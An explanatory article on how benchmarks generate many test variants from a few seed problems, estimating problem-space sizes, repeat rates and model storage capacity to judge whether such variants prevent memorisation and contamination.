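# Benchmark variants generated from a few seed problems: how many there are, and whether they prevent memorisation

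## Seed problems, templates and the worry about memorised tests

A benchmark is a set of test problems with known answers, used to score and compare AI models. Many benchmarks are small because someone has to write and check every problem by hand. To get more problems, a test-maker can use each hand-written problem, called a seed problem, as a template. A program changes the names and numbers in it and works out the new answer. Each problem made this way is called an instance, or variant, and a few dozen seed problems can yield millions of them.

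The method lets test-makers produce large tests with little work. They also use it because a model should not be able to pass by remembering answers if the problems are new each time. How far that is true depends on what a model can remember.

### Why a fixed test wears out

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. Researchers usually post their benchmarks there too, so test problems tend to end up in training data, often with their solutions. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, distinguish exact contamination, where a test item appears word for word, from syntactic contamination, where it appears with synonyms,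 different punctuation or an extra opening phrase. Researchers disagree about whether the syntactic kind should count, since it is hard to tell recall from reasoning once the wording has changed.

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in public software projects. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives its reasons. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task, looking for details they could only have picked up in training. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem. Google's model did so in one case from the task's identification number alone. OpenAI also found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks that an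 earlier model had failed to solve consistently, and some of the tests rejected correct fixes. Flawed tests give contaminated models a further advantage, because a model that has seen the original fix also knows the arbitrary details that a flawed test requires.

The traditional remedy is to keep the test secret. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) argues that hidden test sets largely worked before large language models arrived, but that the risk is much greater for models that train on the whole internet. It also notes that, for image-recognition models, scores on well-known benchmarks predict scores on fresh tests built by the same procedure quite well, so an old test may still rank models correctly even when its scores are too high.

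### From a word problem to a template

Generated tests are a different remedy, and a small example shows how they work. Take an arithmetic problem of the kind that fills primary-school textbooks:

> Maya buys 3 boxes of 8 pencils and shares the pencils equally among 6 children. How many pencils does each child get?

The answer is 3 × 8 ÷ 6 = 4. To turn this seed problem into a template, the test-maker first marks the parts that can change. Here there are five of these slots, and the rest is fixed text:

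> {NAME} buys {B} boxes of {OBJECT} with {N} {OBJECT} in each box, and shares the {OBJECT} equally among {C} children. How many {OBJECT} does each child get?

Each slot then needs a range of values. Suppose NAME comes from a list of 20 first names and OBJECT from a list of 10 small things sold in boxes. B and C are whole numbers from 2 to 10, and N is a whole number from 4 to 12. Each number slot has 9 possible values, which makes 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations of numbers.

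More than half of those make bad problems. With 7 boxes of 5 pencils and 4 children, each child gets 8.75 pencils. So the test-maker adds constraints: C must divide B × N exactly, and each child must get at least 2 objects. That leaves 310 combinations. The last ingredient is the answer formula, B × N ÷ C, which the program evaluates for every instance so that nobody has to solve it by hand. Two draws from the finished template might look like this:

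> Omar buys 5 boxes of marbles with 12 marbles in each box, and shares the marbles equally among 4 children. How many marbles does each child get? (5 × 12 ÷ 4 = 15)

> Lena buys 9 boxes of stickers with 4 stickers in each box, and shares the stickers equally among 6 children. How many stickers does each child get? (9 × 4 ÷ 6 = 6)

A template is a seed problem with some parts replaced by slots, plus the rules for filling the slots and computing the answer. The generator is the program that holds the templates, chooses the values and outputs instances with their answers. Its problem space is the set of all distinct instances it can produce (62,000 for the pencil template alone, counting names and objects). A collision occurs when two independent draws produce the same problem.

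The ranges are easy to get wrong. In *VarBench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) had a language model draft templates from GSM8K, a popular collection of about 8,500 school word problems. One problem concerns a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The model proposed any whole number from 1 to 100 for the blue fibre, but odd numbers give a fractional number of white bolts, so human reviewers had to restrict the slot to even numbers. The reviewers changed around 60% of the ranges and corrected 15% of the solution functions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built 100 templates from the same collection. They checked that the original values satisfied each template's conditions and reproduced the original answer, then read ten random instances per template. These checks matter because an error in a template carries over to every instance drawn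 from it.

### What a generator can vary

The pencil template changes names, objects and numbers. A generator can change more, and it helps to distinguish four kinds of variation.

The shallowest changes are to wording and names, and they leave the calculation the same. For example, a variant might rename Maya to Omar, reorder the sentences, or add a clause saying that the boxes are blue.

Changing the numbers in a problem keeps the operations the same but gives a new answer. The difficulty often stays the same too, as test-makers often assume, but it can change. If Maya buys 6 boxes of 8 pencils for 6 children, a pupil can see that each child gets one box, without multiplying or dividing. Meisner, Luecht and Reckase (1993), in *The Comparability of the Statistical Characteristics of Test Items*, measured this effect at ACT, the American company behind a college admissions test. They wrote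 16 generators, drew eight items from each, and gave every item to about 426 students. For six of the generators, difficulty varied between items by more than chance would explain. One generator produced quadratic equations and asked for the sum of the two solutions. About 56% of students solved the easier versions and about 46% solved the harder ones, in which the middle coefficient was 1 and so was not written out.

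Psychologists who design tests call a feature that changes an item's difficulty a "radical" and one that does not an "incidental". *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* gives the example of memorising a list of numbers. The length of the numbers is a radical, and the digits are incidentals as long as the test-maker leaves out easy numbers such as 222.

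A generator can also vary the structure of the solution. If Maya keeps K pencils for herself before sharing the rest, the formula becomes (B × N − K) ÷ C, and a solver who multiplies and divides as before gets it wrong. Some generators build the structure at random. DyVal, one of the systems that Chen and colleagues survey, generates a random network of quantities that depend on one another, turns it into sentences, and adds a question about the value of the last quantity.

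Finally, a generator can combine several problems. For example, the number of pencils each child gets might become the input to another template about the price of pencils at a school fair, so the solver has to solve both. The combination may be new to the solver even if each part is familiar.

Most templates in current use change only names and numbers. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 templates from school mathematics, finance and engineering. It describes instances of the same template as differing in wording and values but sharing a "reasoning graph", meaning the same steps connected in the same way.

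### Seed problems and random seeds

The word "seed" also has an unrelated meaning in this field. A computer normally calculates random-looking numbers from a starting number called the random seed, and the same random seed always reproduces the same test items. A new random seed would change Maya's name and the number of boxes but not the kind of problem, because the templates come from the seed problems, which stay the same.

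Test-makers use random seeds to keep training and test items apart. *Sophon* (2026), a spatial reasoning test for models that can process images, reserves seed 100 for training data and seeds 42, 43 and 44 for evaluation, and its makers can switch to new evaluation seeds if any of these become contaminated. But the generator is public, so anyone can rebuild the evaluation items exactly, and the separation depends on developers choosing not to train on them.

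Fresh random seeds also allow a simple check for leaked items. *QEncodeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can translate ordinary computing problems into quantum programs, compared a model's scores on a frozen test set and on 126 newly generated instances. The model scored 10.0% on the frozen set and 9.5% on the new one. When it reasoned at length first, it scored 45.4% and 52.4%. These differences are within statistical noise, so they give no sign that the model had an advantage on the frozen items. But both sets came from the same generator, so the comparison cannot show whether the model had already learned the generator's templates.

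### Three levels of memorisation

A model can fit a test too closely at three levels.

Instance memorisation means recalling the answer to a particular item seen in training. A model that has stored Maya's problem with the answer 4 will get it right, and may well answer 4 for Omar's marbles too. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, deliberately produced this effect by training small language models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With around 100 copies in the mix, scores on the test rose to their ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, the same level as models trained without any copies. The largest model had 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards.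 The models had no mathematical ability to fall back on, so the experiment shows pure recall but leaves open how a capable model would behave after seeing the same material.

Template memorisation means recognising a known template and applying its stored solution steps to new values. A model might learn to multiply the first two numbers and divide by the last whenever a problem involves boxes, their contents and children. This works on all 62,000 instances of the pencil template, including ones nobody has generated before, but fails when Maya keeps some pencils for herself. In its taxonomy of test leaks, *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies this as "distributional" contamination, in which the item is new but the template is not. Keeping the test items secret does not prevent this, because the model can solve them without having seen them.

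Generator-specific learning improves a model's performance on any problem from one generator, but not on problems from other sources that need the same skill. Suppose the pencil template is one of 50 by the same test-maker, who always gives the numbers in the order the solution uses them, never includes an irrelevant number, and allows only whole-number answers. A model trained on 40 of the templates could learn these habits and do better on the other ten. Those ten are held-out templates, meaning that none of their instances appeared in training, so remembered templates cannot explain the improvement. But the habits would not help, and could hurt, on a textbook problem that includes the price of the pencils when the solution does not need it.

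Some of this may not be cheating. A pupil who knows to multiply and then divide in sharing problems has learned roughly what the teacher wanted. Angulo and colleagues likewise count prior exposure as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score through something other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Success with a stored template may be good evidence that a model can solve equal-sharing problems, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can reason about arithmetic.

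### From classroom tests to AI benchmarks

Meisner and colleagues trace the technique to 1963, half a century before language models, when Wells Hively developed the "item form", a fixed sentence with variable elements, to specify exactly what a mathematics test covers. In 1973 Durnin and Scandura objected that item forms group problems by how they look and not by the skills needed to solve them. The same objection applies to the 6 boxes of pencils for 6 children. Test developers now call the method automatic item generation. *Automated Item Generation*, a teaching module by Gierl and Lai (2025), says that a single template can produce hundreds or even thousands of items.

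AI researchers use generators for training as well as testing. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 100 generators, covering subjects from algebra to logic and common games. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) contains 50, built specifically to supply training data. Template memorisation and generator-specific learning are therefore practical concerns, since a model may have been trained on a generator very similar to the one later used to test it.

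*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, November 2026), one of the newest examples, tests whether AI agents can read, repair and write the internal numbers ("weights") of other neural networks. An agent might know from its training where a certain feature sits inside a well-known public network. To stop this knowledge from helping, the benchmark regenerates the networks from fresh random seeds, then rotates and reorders their internal coordinates. Each network still computes the same function, but any memorised position is wrong. The 42 tasks do not change, so a method learned for one of them would still work on every regenerated network. All the published results come from a single random seed, 0, so they do not yet show whether scores stay similar across fresh networks.

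### The open question

Nobody seriously doubts that enough variety prevents a model from succeeding by memorising individual questions and answers. People disagree about whether variety also makes the model learn the skill. It may, because nothing simpler works on so many different problems, but the model may instead memorise the generator's templates and recurring patterns.

Angulo and colleagues list regeneration from a published generator among the remedies for distributional contamination. They also advise evaluators to report scores on both the original items and altered ones, and to treat the gap between them as the evidence. Chen and colleagues, however, warn that public rule-generated data may make this kind of contamination more likely, because developers can train on it. A large gap is still a sign that something is wrong, but a small one is harder to interpret, because a model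 trained on the generator's output could do equally well on both sets of items.

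## How a few seed problems become millions of variants

Test-makers usually describe the variety of a generated benchmark by the size of its problem space, a large number they get by multiplying. They then use this number to argue that a model's training data is unlikely to have included any of the test items. However, the multiplication can include problems that do not exist or count the same problem many times. The argument about training data also depends on how the generator draws its items.

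### Multiplying the slots

If the choice in one slot does not restrict the choices in the others, the number of instances is the product of the number of values in each slot (the product rule). Suppose the pencil template keeps its 20 names and 10 objects, but the number of boxes (B), the number of objects per box (N) and the number of children (C) each range from 1 to 50. The template then yields 20 × 10 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 25 million texts.

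The names and objects multiply the number of variants by 200 without changing any answer. Without them, there are 125,000 distinct calculations, or 63,750 if 5 boxes of 12 counts as the same problem as 12 boxes of 5. All of them are solved by multiplying and then dividing.

Constraints break the product rule's assumption that each slot can be filled independently. Under the template's original constraints (exact division, at least 2 objects per child), only about 21,400 of the 125,000 combinations are valid, which reduces the number of texts from 25 million to about 4.3 million. The number of valid combinations depends heavily on the number of children. With 1 child, 2,499 of the 2,500 pairs of B and N work, but with 29 children only 97 do, because either B or N has to be 29. The product of the slot sizes is therefore only an upper limit, and finding the actual number of variants requires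 checking which combinations make valid problems.

The number of variants also grows quickly when templates have slots that don't affect the answer. In *Training and Evaluating Language Models with Template-based Data Generation*, Zhang (2024) had GPT-4 write 7,473 templates for school word problems. The resulting dataset, TemplateGSM, has 1,000 instances of each template, or 7,473,000 problems, and Zhang describes the supply as "effectively infinite". One published template concerns sales over two months. Its program fills in a first name, last name, item, pair of months, year, place, county and two numbers, but only the numbers affect the answer. If each of the other seven slots had just ten values, each calculation could be worded in ten million ways.

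Zhang also calls TemplateGSM more than 500 times larger than MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems, including its training portion. That compares generated instances with hand-written problems. TemplateGSM has fewer templates than MATH has problems, and some templates may share a method. The quality check is also limited, because the pipeline accepts a problem if its solution code runs and returns a result, even if the code answers a different question from the one in the text.

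### How often items repeat

Repeats are rare when the problem space is large. Two formulas show how rare they are, assuming the generator draws every instance with equal probability.

A single set can contain the same problem more than once. A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N, where N is the number of possible problems, so the expected number of matching pairs is about n²/2N. For 1,000 items drawn from the 25 million texts, this is 0.02, so about one such test in fifty would contain a repeat. The same 1,000 items would contain about 4 repeated calculations if all 125,000 were valid, and about 23 if only the 21,400 valid ones are in use.

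Because n is squared, repeats happen sooner than people tend to expect. A repeat becomes more likely than not after about 5,900 draws from 25 million. The same effect makes a shared birthday more likely than not in a group of 23 people.

A test of m items and a training set of T items form m × T pairs with one item from each, so the expected number of matches between them is mT/N. If a model trained on 1 million instances of the template and then took a test of 1,000, about 1,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 25,000,000 = 40 test items, or 4% of the test, would match a training item.

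For the 125,000 calculations, by contrast, the formula gives 8,000 matches, so the average test calculation appears in the training set eight times. Only about one in 3,000 would not appear at all. A test-maker could truthfully report that 96% of the test texts were new to the model, even though its training set contained nearly every calculation behind them.

Real generators rarely draw evenly. The chance that two draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the instances, which is smallest when the probabilities are equal. Suppose the pencil program first picks the number of children at random and then picks a valid pair of B and N. Each number of children comes up equally often, but there are 2,499 valid pairs for 1 child and only 97 for 29 children, so each calculation with 29 children appears about 26 times as often as each calculation with 1 child. Over the whole template,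 this ordinary programming choice nearly doubles the rate of repeated calculations compared with even draws. If half of all draws fell on 1% of the problem space, the rate would rise about 25-fold.

Drawing some instances more often than others raises the overlap between the test and the training data in the same way, provided both favour the same instances. This is likely when the same generator produces both.

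### Building problems from trees

A generator that varies the structure of its problems can produce many more variants from far fewer components. *DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds arithmetic problems as trees. The leaves at the bottom hold numbers, each node above them applies an operation to the nodes beneath it, and the value at the top is the answer. For example, (3 + 7) × (9 − 4) is a tree with three levels, two branches under each operation, four leaves and three operations.

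Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem about how often two independently generated trees are identical. For depth d (the number of levels), width w (the number of branches), k possible operations and n possible leaf values, the probability is:

> 1 / ( k^((w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1)) × n^(w^(d−1)) )

This is the product rule again. Each level has w times as many nodes as the one above it, so there are w^(d−1) leaves at the bottom. Adding up the levels above gives (w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1) operations. Every operation contributes a factor of k and every leaf a factor of n. With two branches, four operations and ten leaf values, the numbers are as follows:

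| Depth | Operations in the tree | Leaves | Arrangements of operations | Distinct trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 400 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 64 | 640,000 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 16,384 | about 1.6 trillion |
| 5 | 15 | 16 | about 1.1 billion | about 10²⁵ |

So two trees of depth 3 have a 1 in 640,000 chance of matching, and two trees of depth 4 have a chance of about 1 in 1.6 trillion. The paper gives a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ for its example of six operations at depth 4. Its formula actually yields 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is 36 times higher but still tiny. The theorem treats 3 × 5 and 5 × 3 as different trees, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

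Shallow trees are more likely to repeat. The paper's easiest arithmetic tests each have 500 problems of depth 2 and width 2. With six operations, the formula gives only 600 possible trees, so each test should contain about 208 pairs of problems with the same tree.

The true figure is probably higher, because the theorem assumes that every operation has the full number of branches. The paper's examples include squares and square roots, which take only one number. That leaves 400 problems with two numbers and 20 with one. If the generator picks the six operations equally often, a third of its draws produce one of those 20 problems. The probability that two draws match is then 1 in 150, four times the theorem's figure, and a test of 500 would contain only about 250 different problems. The generator can add random links and irrelevant descriptions, which would reduce the repetition, but the theorem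 does not account for them.

Zhu and colleagues have another theorem for their graph problems, in which nodes point to one another without a strict hierarchy and the question might be whether a path leads from one node to another. In the main text, they write that the probability that two graphs with n nodes are identical "is bounded by" 1/(n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. A reader would take this to be an upper bound. In the appendix, however, they give it as a lower bound, which means that matches happen at least this often and so doesn't help show that repeats are rare.

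The proof is better than its label suggests. It counts the graphs in which each node has exactly one outgoing link and finds (n − 1)! of them. Allowing more links only adds graphs, so the total is at least that large. If all graphs were equally likely, the probability that two generated graphs match would be at most 1/(n − 1)!, which usefully limits how often graphs repeat. But the appendix does not show that the generator draws all graphs with equal probability. The limit is also weak for small graphs. It is 1 in 720 for the seven-node graphs in the easiest tests, compared with 1 in 362,880 for ten nodes.

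### The BeyondBench guarantee

For *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built a generator that covers 44 tasks, from adding up lists of numbers to Sudoku. They say each task has more than 10¹⁵ distinct instances. If, as they assume, no practical training corpus holds more than 10¹² items, the chance that a test item appears in one is below 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁵, or 1 in 1,000. They limit this claim to exact copies and consider it legitimate for a model to learn a general strategy from similar problems.

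Even taken at face value, the figure of 1 in 1,000 applies to a single test item. Srivastava and colleagues test most models on 1,000 instances of each task variation. At the limit of their guarantee, one of those 1,000 would match a training item on average, and the chance of at least one match would be about 63%. One match would hardly affect the score. Similarly, their statement that collision probability stays below 10⁻⁹ even with a million evaluations covers only the chance that one new item matches any of a million earlier ones. The chance that at least two of the million match each other is about 1 in 2,000, from n²/2N.

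A more serious problem is that Srivastava and colleagues get 10¹⁵ by counting the inputs to the generator, meaning all combinations of settings and random seeds. They conclude that two different inputs produce the same problem with probability at most 10⁻¹⁵. But different inputs can produce identical problems, so the number of inputs is only an upper limit on the number of distinct problems.

Their N-Queens task shows how large the difference can be. The solver must place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another. In the appendix's algorithm, the text of the question depends only on the board size, so a new random seed might change which solution the program finds first but not the question the model gets. The main text gives board sizes from 4 to 12, which makes nine questions. It also mentions optional starting constraints, which would add more, but the appendix describes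 the task as using empty boards. The main text claims more than 10¹² instances each for N-Queens and Boolean satisfiability, a lower figure than the 10¹⁵ claimed for every task.

The Tower of Hanoi task has a similar problem. In this puzzle the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The main text describes 3 to 12 disks, peg labels from 26 characters and random starting positions, and claims more than 10¹⁸ instances. These settings are enough to check the number:

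- Three different labels from 26 characters give 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 possibilities.
- Each disk can start on any of three pegs, and size fixes the order on each peg, so n disks have 3ⁿ starting positions. Adding these up for 3 to 12 disks gives 797,148.
- The product is about 1.2 × 10¹⁰, roughly 80 million times smaller than the claim.

Letting the final position vary freely as well would raise the total to about 5 × 10¹⁵, still 200 times too small. The appendix describes a smaller task, in which 3 to 8 disks all start on peg A and must end on peg C. That gives six puzzles, one for each number of disks, and Srivastava and colleagues get "over 288 distinct problem formulations" from them only by renaming the pegs and changing the notation.

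The appendix also cites the very large number of possible move sequences in the Tower of Hanoi and the 14,772,512 ways to place 16 queens. These figures count the answers a solver might consider or give to a single question, not the number of different questions.

Other tasks easily exceed 10¹⁵. The arithmetic tasks use lists of at least 8 whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and there are about 2.6 × 10²⁶ lists of length 8 alone. But repeats can still be common in a space this large if some problems are drawn much more often than others. The graph-colouring task has eight types of graph and six sizes. One type is the complete graph, in which every point is connected to every other. Relabelling its points changes nothing, so there are only six complete graphs, one for each size. If the generator picks each type and each size equally often, two draws give the same complete graph with probability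 (1/8)² × 1/6, or 1 in 384, however many random graphs the other types contain.

The paper's appendix on contamination contains a better formula. If q is the share of training draws that fall on test items, the chance that at least one test item appears among T training draws is 1 − (1 − q)^T, or roughly 1 − e^(−qT). Srivastava and colleagues point out that the risk depends on qT, and that duplicates and popular sources make q higher than it would be under uniform sampling. The size of the problem space alone therefore doesn't determine the risk. Their experiments all use random seed 42 with public code, so a developer could regenerate the evaluation items and train on them, which would make q large.

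### Chaining known parts

Combining seed problems also produces large counts. If any of S seed problems can fill each of k positions in a chain, there are S^k ordered chains. With 50 seed problems, there are 125,000 chains of three and 312.5 million chains of five, before any names or numbers are changed.

This too is an upper limit, because the output of one problem has to make sense as the input to the next. A number of pencils can feed into a question about total cost, but not into one that needs a date. If only 10 of the 50 problems could follow any given one, there would be 50 × 10 × 10 = 5,000 chains of three. All the chains consist of the same 50 parts. A solver who knows those parts still has to work out which ones a chain uses and how they connect, but does not need a new method for each chain.

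*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) presents the most developed argument from combinations. Its test replaces seed problems with a list of 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring (distracting with an irrelevant point) and modus ponens (the inference "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"), and a list of 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each item, the program picks k skills and one topic at random. The model must write a text on the topic that illustrates all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. Another model grades the text, and the researchers spot-check the grading.

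The order of the skills does not matter, so the number of items is the number of ways to choose k skills from 101, multiplied by the 100 topics. This is about 17 million items for k = 3, 7.9 billion for k = 5 and 127 billion for k = 6.

Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that does well must be producing combinations it never saw in training. They estimated three quantities from RedPajama, a public collection of training text, after removing 17 common skills:

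- The average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences.
- The average topic appears in at most 0.22% of sentences.
- The collection has at most 50 billion sentences.

If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of sentences containing a particular combination of k skills and one topic is the skill frequency to the power k, times the topic frequency, times the number of sentences. For k = 4 this is almost 5, so the average combination might well have appeared several times, and success would not be evidence of novelty. For k = 5 it is about 0.07, so at most about 7% of combinations would appear anywhere in the collection. For k = 6 it is about 0.001.

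The next step assumes the worst case, in which a model succeeds on every combination it has seen, so its remaining successes must be on new ones. If it gets full marks on more than 1.5 times the share it could have seen, more than a third of its successes are on new combinations. On the strictest version of the test, GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of items with k = 5 and 8% with k = 6, taking the best of three attempts at each. Every other model tested scored zero from k = 4 upwards.

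The evidence at k = 5 is weak. GPT-4 scored 12% on 100 combinations, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the threshold is about 10.5%. That threshold is an estimate that depends on the amount of training text, which OpenAI has not disclosed for GPT-4. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, a follow-up from largely the same group, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) assume 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text and estimate that 11% of combinations appear in it. GPT-4's score would then barely exceed the threshold.

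The case at k = 6 is much stronger, because 8% is about 80 times the expected 0.1%. Even if GPT-4 had trained on ten times as much text as RedPajama contains, most of its successes would still use new combinations of skills. The main remaining doubt is whether skills occur independently of each other, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Writers who use one rhetorical device may well use several, so some groups of six skills could be much more common than estimated.

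If the estimate holds, GPT-4 was not retrieving complete answers. It had still almost certainly encountered every individual skill, since each has a Wikipedia entry, which is why Yu and colleagues chose them. They also recognise that the number of combinations does not protect the test from deliberate preparation. Roughly N log N + T log T random items, where N is the number of skills and T the number of topics, are enough to reveal both lists. With 100 topics and one topic per item, someone would need only about 520 of the billions of items, on average, to see every topic. Yu and colleagues therefore released just 10 skills and 10 topics and kept the rest secret.

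Zhao and colleagues then tested what such preparation achieves. They had GPT-4 write texts for random combinations of one, two or three skills, kept the 13,957 that got full marks, and used them to train two small models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The combined texts used only 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48, from areas such as logic and common sense, appeared in training only one at a time. The table shows how often each model got full marks on combinations of these 48 skills, with topics it had not trained on:

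| Skills combined | LLaMA-2 before | LLaMA-2 after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 37% | 8% | 49% |
| 4 | 1% | 9% | 1% | 26% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% | 1% | 13% |

Neither model had trained on any text combining four or five skills. The 53 skills and 50 training topics allow about 1.2 million items that combine three skills, and the training set contained only 3,603 of them, or 0.3%. Better knowledge of the individual skills explains only part of the gain. After training on single-skill texts alone, LLaMA-2 reached 5% on combinations of three skills and Mistral reached 20%.

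Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. This may be right, but the models were also given thousands of examples of good answers to this test, and the instructions and scoring rules stayed the same when the skills changed. A second grader, Claude 3 Opus, confirmed the improvement, so it probably did not come only from GPT-4 favouring texts that resembled its own, but the task was still the same. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models learned a general ability to combine skills or something specific to this generator. In either case, a few thousand examples were enough to raise scores across billions of possible items.

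### Choosing a few instances on purpose

A test-maker can get variety without generating millions of instances. Combinatorial test design, a technique from software testing, selects a small set of instances that together cover every pair of slot values. Testers use it because many faults appear only when two particular settings occur together, and few require a combination of three or more.

In *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design*, Bradbury and More (2024) apply the idea to HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming tasks. One task asks for a program that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Their template for it has three slots with three values each, which gives 27 possible wordings. The list may contain "numbers", "float values" or "measurements"; the limit may be a "threshold", a "minimum distance"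 or a "tolerance"; and the entries may be "values", "elements" or "data points".

Nine of them are enough to cover all pairs. In this grid, each cell is one instance, made from its row, its column and the word in the cell:

| | threshold | minimum distance | tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **numbers** | values | elements | data points |
| **float values** | data points | values | elements |
| **measurements** | elements | data points | values |

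Every row meets every column once, and each word in the cells occurs exactly once in each row and each column, so no pair is missing. Fewer than nine instances could not cover every pair, since there are nine combinations of row and column alone. The saving grows with the number of slots. Thirteen slots with three values each have about 1.6 million combinations, but 15 well-chosen instances can cover every pair.

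Bradbury and More made five versions of each template, which is too few for full coverage here because five versions contain at most 15 of the 27 pairs. They tried the method on ten HumanEval tasks with four models and measured the share of program checks that each model's code passed. All four did worse on the new versions than on the originals, with average drops ranging from about 5 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 14 for Llama 3.1. Bradbury and More take this as a sign that the original tasks had leaked into training data.

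Ten tasks is a small sample, and results varied widely between the five sets of rewritten tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.8% on one set and 72.2% on another, compared with 97.5% on the originals. Rewording that was meant to keep the difficulty the same can evidently change a model's score a good deal, so some of the drop may come from less familiar or less clear phrasing rather than the loss of memorised answers.

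### Texts, calculations and methods

All 27 versions of the HumanEval task require the same program. The pencil template produces millions of texts and thousands of calculations, but the same method solves them all. The number of texts matters for instance memorisation, and the number of methods matters for template memorisation.

The overlap formula also works for methods. Suppose a model trains on 1 million instances from a generator. If they all come from the pencil template, the same method appears a million times. TemplateGSM has at most 7,473 methods, so a random million of its problems would include each one well over 100 times. For the trees with four operations and two branches, each arrangement of operations can count as a method. At depth 3 there are 64 arrangements, and each appears about 15,600 times. At depth 4 there are 16,384, and each appears about 61 times, even though nearly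 all of the 1.6 trillion individual problems are absent from the training data.

At depth 5, however, there are about 1.1 billion arrangements, so a million training problems can include at most 0.1% of them. To pass such a test, a model would have to assemble most solutions from the four operations it knows rather than recall complete methods. Few generators come with such a count, but iGSM, which builds arithmetic word problems with random structures, has a published count of its solution templates.

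## What a model would have to store to pass

Srivastava and colleagues claim that each BeyondBench task has at least 10¹⁵ instances. No training set could cover that many, and no model could store all the answers. But a model can pass a test without storing every answer, using methods that need very little storage.

### A table of every answer

One bit stores the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 values, so an answer that could be any of about a thousand equally likely numbers takes 10 bits. Storing the answers to 10¹⁵ instances therefore takes 10¹⁶ bits, or 1.25 million gigabytes. This leaves out the text of the questions, which generously assumes that the model can tell from each question which answer to look up.

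Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can hold by training small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern to learn. They then calculated how many bits each trained model would save in a full description of the strings. The saving grew as they added strings and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

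Other measurements are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, found about 2 bits per parameter when models had seen each of a set of invented facts 1,000 times. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found about 0.8 with small two-layer models and random answers. The rate depends on the data and the training, but the differences hardly matter for a table this large. The largest model that Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used to relate size to factual knowledge has 1.6 trillion parameters. Such a model falls short at any of these rates:

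| Bits per parameter | Capacity of the model | Size of the answer table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.785 (Song and Ye) | 1.3 trillion bits | about 8,000 times the capacity |
| 2 (*Physics of Language Models*) | 3.2 trillion bits | about 3,100 times |
| 3.6 (Morris and colleagues) | 5.8 trillion bits | about 1,700 times |
| 16 (every bit of a 16-bit parameter) | 25.6 trillion bits | about 390 times |

The last row does not depend on any experiment, because a file's size limits how much information it can hold. Even if every answer were yes or no, the table would be 39 times too large to fit in the file.

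This limit matters because researchers dispute the measured rates. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies underestimated capacity by training too briefly and tuning too little. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, and the network width needed for perfect recall grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But their parameter formula leaves out the embedding table, which has a row of numbers for every entity and grew with the dataset.

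They also cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorise N labelled sequences, or about 32 million parameters for 10¹⁵ sequences. But 10¹⁵ yes-or-no labels contain 10¹⁵ bits, so each parameter would have to hold about 32 million bits. Parameters in real models have 16 or 32 bits.

### A table of one test, or a list of templates

A published test set is much smaller than the space of variants it comes from. The answers to 1,000 items take 10,000 bits. Storing the text of every item as well, at 400 characters each and 8 bits per character, adds 3.2 million bits, which needs about 1.6 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters holds about 14 billion bits at that rate, so the whole test would take up about 0.02% of its capacity.

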